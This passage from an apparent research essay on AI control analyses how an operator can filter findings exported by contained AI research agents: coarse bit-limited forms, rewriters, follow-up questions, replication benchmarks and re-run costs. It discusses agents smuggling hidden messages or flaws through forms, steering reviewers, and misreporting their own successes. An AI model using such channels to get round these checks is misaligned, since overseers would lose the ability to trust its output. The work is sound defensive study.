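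The simplest precaution is a coarser grid of permitted values. Halving the number of values in all seven fields of the learning-rate form reduces its capacity from 26 bits to 19. In the one-in-a-billion example, the chance of a flawed form falls from 6.5% to 0.05%. However, a coarser grid is less precise. If the 32 permitted learning rates run from 0.00001 to 0.01 in equal ratios, each is 1.25 times the last. With 16 values the ratio is 1.58, and a method that works only in a narrow range may fail. The trusted team can search between the permitted values itself, but each bit it removes from the form roughly doubles the number of settings it has to try.

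Coarse grids should also make it harder to smuggle out trained numbers. Thirteen fields with 16 values each carry 52 bits instead of 208. Morris and colleagues found that, for a given total size, their method worked best with 32-bit numbers, which suggests that heavy rounding would damage it.

Rounding doesn't help with a constant like Q, where every digit matters, so the trusted team should generate its own constant and check whether the finding still holds. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it would be reasonable to let other users of Dual EC generate their own points. If a claim holds only with the agents' constant, the operator should treat that constant as an artifact.

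The search for BADA55 curves worked because the designer could see the result before publishing the seed. The trusted side should therefore draw its seeds after the form arrives. It should also commit, before anyone reads the form, to its usual settings for everything the form leaves open. These steps add almost no work, since a fair test needs several seeds anyway, but the usual settings may not suit the agents' method.

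Free text is harder to restrict. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition problems as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long and compressed to about half as many bits. If a trusted model similarly shortened a 400-token description to 100 tokens, its maximum capacity would fall from about 6,800 bits to 1,700. Rewriting also destroys messages that depend on the exact choice of words.

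However, the agents may try to manipulate the rewriter, since it has to read the original. It also shouldn't come from the same model family as the agents, because of the risk of subliminal learning. If the original's choice of facts is misleading, a faithful summary will be misleading too. A shorter text is also more likely to lack a detail the trusted team needs.

The operator can limit misleading selection by choosing the question and designing the test, so that the agents can't propose a weak test. With a perfect test, the operator in the earlier example would adopt the method only in the 30% of cases where it is safe. The operator should also require an answer to every question, including the ones where the method failed. Answers to 50 yes-or-no questions take 50 bits, about five times as many as a choice among 1,000 findings, but they leave the agents less freedom because each question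 has only one true answer and the re-runs will remove most of the false ones.

This approach takes a lot of work because the team has to re-run all 50 experiments, and for many safety properties nobody can design a perfect test. It also gives up the agents' own ideas, which may be the most valuable thing they produce. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents' methods did far better than the existing ones. As a compromise, the agents could choose the experiments while a recorder outside their control counts how many they try. If the form in the honesty example showed 20 tests, the operator would arrive at 33% instead of 81%. A field with 32 possible counts would add five bits, because the agents can influence the count by running more tests.

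Finally, the operator can set a yearly bit budget. A budget of 1,000 bits would allow 38 learning-rate forms or six forms of 160 bits. Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. With a tight budget, the operator would have to discard or delay many good findings. To choose the budget's size, the operator must guess the length of the shortest dangerous message, as the designers of the low-bandwidth Oracle had to.

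That length may also shrink over time. In the ten-bit experiment, a better questioner achieved more with the same number of answers on the programming and expert questions. As the trusted side's models improve, a budget that is cautious this year could be generous next year. A budget also counts all bits equally, although one bit about whether a safety method works can matter more than a thousand about learning rates. The operator could therefore give low-stakes claims a fairly generous budget and require a human-designed test and a higher standard of proof for any claim that would change how the company controls its models.

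## Whether a trusted team can rebuild a result from its description

The less a specification contains, the more the trusted team has to guess, and one wrong guess can make a true finding fail to replicate. Researchers have the same difficulty with published papers, even though a paper is many times longer than a form. Recent tests have measured how often AI agents can rebuild an experiment from a paper and why they fail.

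### Papers with and without code

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) picked one result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference for agents to reproduce. They chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. Before any agent started, they fixed the target value, tolerance and computing limit. How much the agent had to rebuild depended on what the original researchers had released.

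| Available to the agent | Agent's task | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | Write the method from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Four agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek did best on the papers with code and Muse Spark on those without. When the agents had to write the method themselves, they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts, or 10%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest models can do.

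A language model also sorted the attempts by what mainly went wrong.

| Type of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target value | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 (one still succeeded) |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
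| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number found in the released files | 9 |

Many of these failures seem to come from bad working habits. Among the attempts without code, 38 failed because the agent never compared its rebuilt method with the paper's numbers. The agents that succeeded made this comparison before using much compute. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so a more careful team could probably do better from the same text. The 76 near misses are harder to interpret because no human repeated the experiments on the same machines. The cause may be the agent, the seeds, the hardware or the paper.

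Papers without code may also be harder or less carefully written, so missing code may not explain the whole drop from 41% to 15%. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by deleting functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from the working code of four papers. The agent had to write the missing functions, run the experiment and get every result to within 5% of the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and on 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models' success rates were close to zero. The paper's text also mattered more when more code was missing.

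Newer models would do better, but the pattern matters for any team. If success on each of the two missing functions were independent, Claude's success rate would fall from 36.5% for one to about 13% (0.365²) for both, which is not far from the actual figure. Small uncertainties compound in the same way, so a team with a 90% chance of getting each detail right will get ten details right only 35% of the time.

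Trying again helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. With one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded on 35.3% of the tasks in a single attempt and on 48.2% in at least one of five. Five independent attempts would have raised the rate to 89%. The model evidently kept failing the same tasks, so a team that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

### Newer models and other sciences

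In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, though mostly outside machine learning. Their 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry, where researchers run simulations in specialist software. The agent receives a paper and the software, and must write a program that carries out a key experiment. The graders run that program from scratch and score its output against typically about 38 criteria. A score above 90% counts as a full reproduction.

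The ten agents ran on GPT-6-Astra, Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY3. GPT-6-Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 results (14%), followed by Fable 5.1 with 12. Together, the agents fully reproduced only 22. Yet GPT-6-Astra's average score was 59%, so it usually reproduced a good part of a result.

The agents were better at setting up and running simulations than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both setting up and running, only 53 passed overall. A simulation can run smoothly and still model the wrong object. According to a Chinese news article by 黄 (2026), *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, GPT-6-Astra copied a key dimension of a smartphone antenna into its parameter file but left it out of the simulated antenna.

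The 14% figure is probably too pessimistic for a claim like the one about the learning-rate schedule. To check that claim, a trusted team only needs to find out whether one effect appears, using software it works with every day. Average scores also varied greatly by subject, with 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters. Still, the results show that strong current models can't yet reliably turn a paper into a working experiment.

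### Working from a description alone

The closest test of the specification strategy comes from economics and political science. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used 48 papers whose results human reviewers had already confirmed with the original code and data. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods, leaving out all the results. The agents received only this description, the data and blank tables to fill in.

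The best agent combined GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents. Its success depended heavily on the pass mark. The table covers regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one variable is related to another.

| Pass mark | Share of the agent's coefficients that pass |
|---|---|
| Same sign as the original | 91% |
| Within the original's 95% confidence interval | over 80% |
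| Within 2% of the original value | 43% |

The table covers only the coefficients the agent produced, about 81% of the total. Because reviewers had confirmed all these papers, each miss resembles a false rejection, and a strict pass mark would have rejected more than half of these good results. But a lenient one is easy to meet by chance, since 68% of the original coefficients were positive and always guessing "positive" would have matched those.

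These rates are much higher than those for machine learning papers without code. The agents had some advantages that a trusted team would lack, including the original data and a template for every table. Even so, the study suggests that a description without code or results can be enough to rebuild much ordinary quantitative work, provided someone writes it for this purpose.

### What the descriptions leave out

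When the agents' results differed from the originals, the most common cause was an imprecise description of the method in the paper. One dataset used numbers to code each person's political party, but the paper didn't specify which number meant Democrat. One agent assumed 100, while another correctly chose 200 and got closer to the published table. Another paper didn't specify which version of a standard statistic it used. One agent accepted its software's default, while another worked out the right version.

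*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) measured how common such gaps are in machine learning. It drew on PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts listed everything someone would need to do to replicate certain conference papers, and compared 8,921 of these requirements with the text of the 23 papers they came from. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and only 37.3% of those about writing code.

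Missing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training, made up 26.2% of the gaps. If each requirement that a paper didn't fully specify counts as one gap, this comes to about 1,280 missing settings, or 55 per paper, though the true number is probably lower because some requirements may concern the same setting. Specifying 55 settings with 16 permitted values each would take 220 bits, more than the whole 40-field form.

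Filling the gaps in a description doesn't guarantee that a team can rebuild the result. Liu and colleagues also converted papers into research packages with code, complete settings and a record of failed attempts. Agents with the package answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents with the paper and its code repository. Their success at reproducing the experiments rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. More than a third of the attempts still failed, presumably because the agents lacked skill or persistence, or because something was still missing.

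### Detail against capacity

Each detail on the form makes success more likely but also gives the agents another choice to exploit. Suppose a result depends on ten details that the form leaves open, and the team's usual setting works 90% of the time for each. The team then succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the form specifies eight of the ten, the success rate rises to 81% (0.9²).

With 16 permitted values each, the eight details add 32 bits and multiply the number of possible forms by about 4.3 billion. In the earlier example, one form in a billion had a hidden flaw, and agents with a 26-bit form had about a 6.5% chance of finding a flawed one. With 58 bits they would almost certainly find one. The operator doesn't know in advance which eight details matter, so to be safe it might ask for all 55 missing settings, which would add 220 bits.

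Follow-up questions could greatly reduce the number of bits needed. The trusted team would first try the experiment with its usual settings. If that failed, the team would vary those settings to see which ones affect the result, and ask only about them. Doubling the length of the warm-up, for instance, might make no difference, so the team wouldn't need to ask about it. Eight answers with 16 permitted values each would take 32 bits instead of 220. The answer about party codes would take one bit if the only candidates were 100 and 200. Haiku's yes-or-no questions to Opus also let the side that needed help choose what to ask.

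Questions also carry information into the contained environment. Agents who learn where the team is stuck could tailor their answers to steer it. To prevent this, the operator could make the agents record every setting before the form leaves, then move the record to a machine they can't alter. A simple program would release only the entries the team requests, and the agents would never see the questions. None of the benchmarks above let agents question the original researchers, so we can't tell from them how much this would help.

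Some of the extra bits may be better used for intermediate results than for settings. For example, the form could include the loss that the usual learning-rate schedule reached after 1,000 steps, chosen from 64 permitted values, which would add six bits. If the team's own baseline gave a very different loss, the team would know before testing the new schedule that its setup differed from the agents'. Many of the failures that Salunkhe and colleagues recorded resulted from the lack of such comparisons.

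The people who write the code shouldn't see the claimed final result. In early trials by Kohler and colleagues, agents that could see the original results often copied them. A person who knows the expected answer may likewise keep adjusting the experiment until it gives that answer. The reader who checks the form can withhold the claimed saving of 8% from them and use it only to set the pass mark.

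The agents could also rehearse the replication before exporting anything. A second contained agent would try to rebuild the experiment from the form, without access to the first agent's files. If it failed, the agents would revise their entries on the form, which uses no extra capacity as long as the schema stays the same. However, a copy of the same model will tend to fill gaps the same way as the original, so the rehearsal may succeed where an outside team would fail.

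### How many true findings the team rejects

Let q be the share of claims that are true, s the chance that a true claim passes the re-run, and f the chance that a false one passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(true | pass) = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

P(true | fail) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

Suppose that half of the agents' claims are true, and that 40% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones pass. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 true ones and 10 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is 95% likely to be true. But the team also rejects 300 true claims and 490 false ones, so a claim that fails is still 38% likely to be true.

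The table shows how these figures change with the team's success rate. The lowest rate in the table is the best that Salunkhe and colleagues found for papers without code.

| Chance that a true claim passes | True claims rejected, out of 500 | Chance that a passed claim is true | Chance that a failed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 425 | 88% | 46% |
| 40% | 300 | 95% | 38% |
| 80% | 100 | 98% | 17% |

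Raising the success rate from 40% to 80% hardly changes what a pass means. The main benefits are that the operator loses 100 true findings instead of 300, and that a failure becomes much stronger evidence against a claim. At a 15% success rate, a failure is almost no evidence, lowering the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 46%.

These results also depend on how often the agents are right. If only one claim in ten is true and the team's success rate is 40%, a passed claim is 69% likely to be true and a failed one 6%. An operator could estimate the share of true claims by having its best people check a random sample, with plenty of time and as many follow-up questions as they want.

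Relaxing the pass mark is a poor way to avoid rejecting true findings. Suppose the team accepts any result with the right sign, and 91% of true claims pass, as in the test by Kohler and colleagues. If there is no real effect, the sign will still be right about half the time. If half of the claims are true, a claim that passes would then have only a 65% chance of being true.

A second attempt with better information works better. Suppose the team asks follow-up questions about all 790 failed claims, and half of the 300 true ones then pass, along with 2% of the false ones. That recovers 150 true findings and lets in about 10 more false ones. A passed claim is still 95% likely to be true, while the chance that a failed one is true falls from 38% to 24%. The operator should limit the number of attempts in advance, since each one gives false claims another chance to pass. It should also record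 the remaining failures as unconfirmed rather than disproved, to avoid misleading anyone who later works on the same question.

### People or a weaker model

Human experts can succeed at this work more often than the agents in *RECLAIM* did. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort, reported by Edward Raff in 2019, that replicated 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Those papers were different and older, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' 15%. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that human researchers also did better than the models of the time when OpenAI introduced PaperBench.

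But people may not be able to keep up with hundreds of agents. An operator could give some of the work to an AI model it trusts, perhaps because the model is too weak to carry out a sophisticated deception. However, such a model may also be too weak to replicate a stronger model's research.

Training can provide some of the missing skill. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour to redo the experiment behind it. The agent has only a seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to design a smaller version of the experiment. Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 242 of the tasks and named the result Faraday. They kept the other 68, which apply AI to other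 sciences, for testing.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Before training, the same model had scored lowest of all the agents. An automated search for better instructions barely improved GPT-5.5, so differences in how the instructions were worded don't fully explain Faraday's advantage.

These scores come from an AI judge and are not success rates. The judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts, at 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts' rankings also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.30. In a separate check of 41 cases where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, experts preferred it to both rivals in 29.

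More importantly for an operator, Faraday gives the coding to GPT-5.5, which has an estimated 5 trillion parameters, about 185 times as many as Faraday. In one task, the coding agent couldn't get a network to learn a pattern and tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. In an announcement, Inherent (2026), which developed Faraday, presents this arrangement as a form of scientific oversight.

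This shows that a small model can catch a stronger one taking shortcuts, but GPT-5.5 wasn't trying to sabotage the experiments. The operator would also have to trust the coding tool, like any other software on the trusted side. Faraday's results therefore don't show that a small trusted model could do the job by itself.

Better tools and more effort can partly make up for a weak model. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got the sign right for 78% of its coefficients in one program and 91% in OpenCode, where it used more than twice as many tokens. But a person or a fixed program should apply the pass mark, because a weak model can misjudge its own success. In *RECLAIM*, MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but the auditor confirmed only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when it had 27.

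The trusted team is likely to have the most trouble rebuilding unfamiliar findings. On Replica, every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models' training data contained less about those papers, and partly because recent experiments are larger and harder to scale down. A discovery from the contained environment would be newer than anything in the trusted model's training data.

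Suppose 250 of the 500 true claims are routine and pass 70% of the time, and the other 250 are unusual and pass 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but 175 of the 200 true claims that pass are routine, and the team has rejected 225 of the 250 unusual ones. An operator who can't afford human experts for every claim could let the trusted model try first, then give the experts the failed claims that would matter most if true.

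## What re-running costs in compute and reviewers' time

A trusted team only has to repeat the experiments behind the claims it receives, not the hundreds of others the agents may have run that led nowhere. Re-running can therefore take far less compute and time than the original research. It can also take more if the effect is small, the measurements are noisy, or the finding came from one large run.

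### A simple cost model

Suppose the agents run n experiments and export m claims. For each claim, the trusted team trains r models with the new method and r with the baseline. Each side of such a comparison is called an arm. If one trusted run costs k times as much as the agents' average experiment, the trusted side's compute as a fraction of the agents' is

overhead = 2rmk / n

With five runs per arm and k = 1, the two sides use the same amount of compute when the agents run ten experiments for every claim they export.

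To estimate the cost of testing the learning-rate claim, suppose each of the 20,000 steps processes a million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run of the one-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into money using the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in training, and the price per chip-hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges they assume, a run takes 135 chip-hours and costs $270.

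If the agents tried 700 schedules at this size, they spent about $189,000. Five runs with the winning schedule and five with the usual one would cost the trusted team about $2,600, or 1.4% as much. Suppose instead that the agents worked out the schedule in theory and tested it only once, against one baseline run, on a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text. Each run costs a hundred times more, so they spent $54,000. The trusted team's ten runs would cost about $263,000, nearly five times as much as the original research.

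The team also pays to re-run claims that fail. In the earlier example, a team that passed 40% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones confirmed 210 findings out of 1,000 claims. At ten runs per claim, each confirmed finding takes about 48 runs and costs about $12,500.

### Exploration and final runs

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. Karpathy said it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster (Kahn 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Testing the 20 improvements separately, with five runs with each change and five without, would take 200 runs, or 29% as many as the agent made. Testing them all together would take ten runs, or 1.4%. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, quotes another count he posted, of 276 experiments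 with 29 improvements kept. Testing those separately would take 290 runs, more than the search took.

Counting runs understates the compute needed for the combined test, because the agent's experiments were short. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent ran about 12 experiments an hour, while the full training took 2.02 hours before the improvements and 1.80 hours after. Five full training runs with the improvements and five without would take about 19 hours. That is 40% of the agent's two days, if it had a machine of the same size.

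*How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) describes a similar search that the chip company Cerebras ran with two different models as the researcher. Both models settled on a longer cooldown as the main improvement, and one of them raised the cooldown's share of training in stages from 50% to 95%. That model kept 67% of the changes it tried, while the other kept 17%. If every kept change became a claim and each claim were run ten times, the runs would take 6.7 times as much compute as the first model's search and 1.7 times as much as the second's. An operator should therefore ask for the final setting and ignore the steps that led to it.

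In Prime Intellect's contest, confirming a record would take little compute compared with the very wide search that preceded it. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours for some 10,000 runs, an average of 1.4 chip-hours each, and Prime Intellect reports that one of the records rested on 31 runs. Even with 31 runs in each of two arms, confirming a record would take about 87 chip-hours, or 0.6% of the total. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the average includes runs that an agent stopped early.

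AI companies also spend most of their research compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, rather than on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Repeating every final run once would increase each company's research compute spending by those percentages, though a proper comparison with a baseline would cost several times more. The estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure spending, which overstates experiments' share of the computation because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The OpenAI estimate is for 2024 and comes from an earlier analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

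Smaller developers can split their compute between experiments and final training runs very differently. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has three billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, slightly more than half as many as the final run. Repeating the final run once would add about two-thirds to the project's total compute. But the developers made most of their design choices using much smaller models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes test runs with about one billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, each needing roughly 1/600 of the final run's computation. A trusted team could do ten of these test runs with less than 2% of the final run's computation.

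OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI. Inference is the computation a model does to produce its output, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the compute used in training runs, but it suggests that a large company will accept a safety overhead of about this size.

### How many runs a comparison needs

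The examples so far assume five runs per arm, but the right number depends on the size of the effect compared with run-to-run variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final loss between runs, and let δ be the true difference between the two methods. The difference between two averages of r runs has a standard error of σ√(2/r). For significance at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

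δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/r)

Solving for r gives

r = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

The team needs four runs per arm if the effect is twice the run-to-run variation, 16 if they are equal, and 63 if the effect is half the variation. The formula assumes that the team already knows the variation, σ. If it has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs one or two more per arm. With an 80% chance of success, the team will still reject one true claim in five by bad luck. Raising the chance to 90% takes about a third more runs.

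If the learning-rate claim is true, the new schedule needs 18,400 steps to match the usual one. The trusted team's test uses 19,000 steps, about 3.3% more. If each additional 1% of steps near the end of training lowers the loss by 0.0015, the new schedule's loss in the test should be about 0.005 lower than the usual schedule's. The table shows how many runs it would take to detect that difference, given the variation in three real training setups.

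| Training setup | Run-to-run variation in loss | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's contest, 124 million parameters | about 0.0013 | 2 |
| *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, small model, 10 billion tokens | about 0.0028 | 5 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 43 |

Only the last of these is a published standard deviation, which *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated from five runs. The others follow from published tests. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* required an eight-run average to beat the target by 0.00141, a margin that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) ran each method three times, and its test statistic for a gap of 0.0153 implies a variation of about 0.0028.

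The compute needed to test the same claim could thus vary twentyfold, so the trusted team should first measure the noise in its own setup. The team could also make the effect larger by running both schedules for the full 20,000 steps. The new schedule would then be 8.7% ahead, with a loss about 0.013 lower, and seven runs per arm would be enough even in the noisiest setup. A pass would show that the new schedule is better but would no longer establish a saving of at least 5%.

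Loss is unusually steady from run to run. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. Its error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. They applied a sample-size formula to differences in accuracy between groups of speakers and found that a comparison could need from 1 to 94 runs per arm. Because they estimated the variation from only six runs, they treat 94 as "more than anyone will train". Testing claims on new data, as defenders of replication recommend, may therefore take many more runs than repeating the original measurement.

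The usual error bar covers only the choice of test questions, so it doesn't reveal this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large in one project. Researchers often don't have enough compute to measure it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* calls repeated training at every size prohibitive and repeats it at only one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly uses single runs, but trains one three-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Its main results held for all three, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

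*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its models, which had up to 3.1 billion parameters, and notes that this is uncommon at such sizes. In one setting, training broke down completely on one of the three seeds. An operator who demands five or more runs per arm holds the agents to a higher standard than much published research meets.

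### Smaller models and cheaper screening

The team can save the most compute by testing smaller models. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth as much compute to train. The team could test the learning-rate claim at 100 million parameters, with 43 runs per arm, using less compute than one run at a billion. It could repeat this at two or three sizes to see whether the gain shrinks as models grow, then make a single pair of runs at full size.

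How well small models predict large ones depends on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models with 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 different datasets, to predict which datasets would work best at one billion parameters. The predictions were more reliable on benchmarks where the spread in the models' scores was large relative to the noise. This ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in reliability between benchmarks. When they extrapolated from small models to one with 13 billion parameters, the error was around 2–3% on four of the benchmarks. That may be accurate enough for choosing a dataset, but the error could easily hide the small gain from a better schedule.

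Small tests can also miss an effect. When Hugging Face stopped its one-billion-parameter model from using unrelated documents in the same training sequence, neither the loss nor the test scores changed noticeably. The same change mattered for training speed when the developers extended SmolLM3 to much longer texts. A trusted team that saw only the small test would have rejected a useful finding.

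Heineman and colleagues also found a way to estimate noise from a single training run. They trained 20 models of one billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the variation between these runs closely tracked the variation among the last few saved versions of a single run. A team could use those versions to estimate which measures are noisy before training with more seeds. This would be less reliable for the learning-rate claim, because a different cooldown affects how much the model changes in its last steps.

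Another way to reduce the number of runs is to give every claim a small first test and do more runs only if it passes. Suppose the team has 100 claims like the one about the schedule, half of them true, and the variation is 0.0028. It first makes one run per arm and drops every claim whose method doesn't beat the baseline. About 45 of the true claims and 25 of the false ones survive. Giving these 70 another four runs per arm brings the total to 760 runs instead of 1,000, but the team loses about five true claims. The total falls further if most claims are false, to about 630 runs if only ten of the 100 are true.

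Prime Intellect's best agents tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the noise justified it. Weaker agents abandoned whole families of methods after a single seed. A trusted team under pressure to save compute could easily make the same mistake.

Claims about the same training setup can share a baseline. Testing 20 claims separately, with five runs of each new method and five of its baseline, takes 200 runs. The team could instead run one shared baseline 20 times and each new method five times, for a total of 120 runs. The shared baseline needs more runs than each method because a chance error in its average would bias all 20 results in the same direction.

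The two arms can also share seeds, so that each pair of runs starts from the same weights and uses the data in the same order. If ρ is the correlation between the two losses in a pair, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.75 would reduce 43 runs per arm to 11. In the contest, Prime Intellect found that repeating a run with the same seed changed the loss much less than changing the seed did, and several agents used this to detect small gains.

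The evidence from other setups is mixed. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs in which the initial weights mattered a lot and later randomness hardly at all. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by contrast, changing only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both the data order and the initial weights. It cites earlier work in which a slight instability was enough to cause most of the variation. If so, changing the schedule could have much the same effect as changing the seed, and sharing seeds would save little.

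### Bundles and spot checks

Karpathy tested his agent's 20 improvements together on the larger model. A trusted team could also test improvements as a bundle, which would reduce 200 runs to ten. If the bundle failed, the team could split it in half and test each part. If it passed, the team would know the combination works, but some of the changes might have no effect or make the result worse. Prime Intellect improved one of its agents' records by about 20 steps just by removing unhelpful components and readjusting some settings.

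Useless components also weaken the filter. If an operator releases all of a successful bundle, every choice in it gets through, including those that made no measurable difference to the result. The agents could have made some of those choices for another purpose.

A factorial design avoids much of this problem. To test 20 changes, the team makes 32 runs and includes each change in half of them, using a different half for each change. Every change then has 16 runs with it and 16 without. Testing each change separately at that precision would take 640 runs in total. The design works well only if the effects of the changes roughly add up, and some effects in the contest did not. One agent found pairs of changes that made training worse individually but better together, and another found that a new change had made two earlier ones useless.

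Of the options, re-running a random sample of claims takes the least compute and reviewers' time. OpenAI has done something similar in a public training contest. The contest's rules, in *Record submissions*, require entrants to show a minimum improvement at the 1% significance level. OpenAI doesn't check every entry, but it says it will verify the top ones over time and may disqualify results that nobody can reproduce.

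Re-running a random sample of claims can reveal that many are false, but it keeps few of the false ones from reaching users. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false, false claims always fail when re-run, and the team re-runs ten claims at random. The team has about a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim, but on average it will remove only three. The other 27 will reach users if the operator releases everything the team didn't sample. The threat of disqualification may deter a contestant with a reputation to protect, but it isn't clear that it would deter an AI agent. The operator should therefore keep the unsampled claims in quarantine.

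### What people can read

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write around 10,000 times as much as these people could read. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, the ratio will reach about a million within four years. Agents that spend time waiting for experiments would write less, but even a hundredth of this output would be far more than these people could read.

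Short forms largely solve the reading problem. If each of the 10,000 agents exported one 200-word form a day, they would produce two million words, or 2% of what a thousand people can read in that time. But reviewers also have to judge whether each experiment is safe and worthwhile, which at 15 minutes a form would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. If each re-run cost as much as the learning-rate test, the total would be about $26 million a day. The operator would therefore have to limit the number of exports long before its staff ran out of time to read them.

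Fifty forms a day would be much more manageable. Two readers could judge them, and the runs would cost about $48 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts at about $50 billion.

Readers may also become less careful. Lermen points out that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it properly once the first few results are good. Setting the pass mark in advance protects the re-run from this, but not the readers' safety check. The operator could occasionally insert a deliberately dangerous form to test whether the readers reject it.

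### Labour and delay

Writing the code can cost more than running it. If an engineer on the trusted side needs two days per claim to write and check an implementation, at $100 an hour, the labour costs $1,600. The ten runs of the learning-rate test come to more than that, about $2,600, but 16 runs for a model as small as the one in Prime Intellect's contest would cost less than $50. The labour for eleven claims would cost about as much as the $18,000 spent on computing and model use in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. At 50 claims a day, the operator would need 100 engineers, or a trusted AI model good enough to replace most of them.

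Isolating experiments in a sandbox adds work. Staff at Cerebras spent more time fixing its permissions than running experiments, because programs inside the sandbox couldn't find the graphics processor and the software installer stopped working. A trusted environment shared by many teams would spread this work over many claims.

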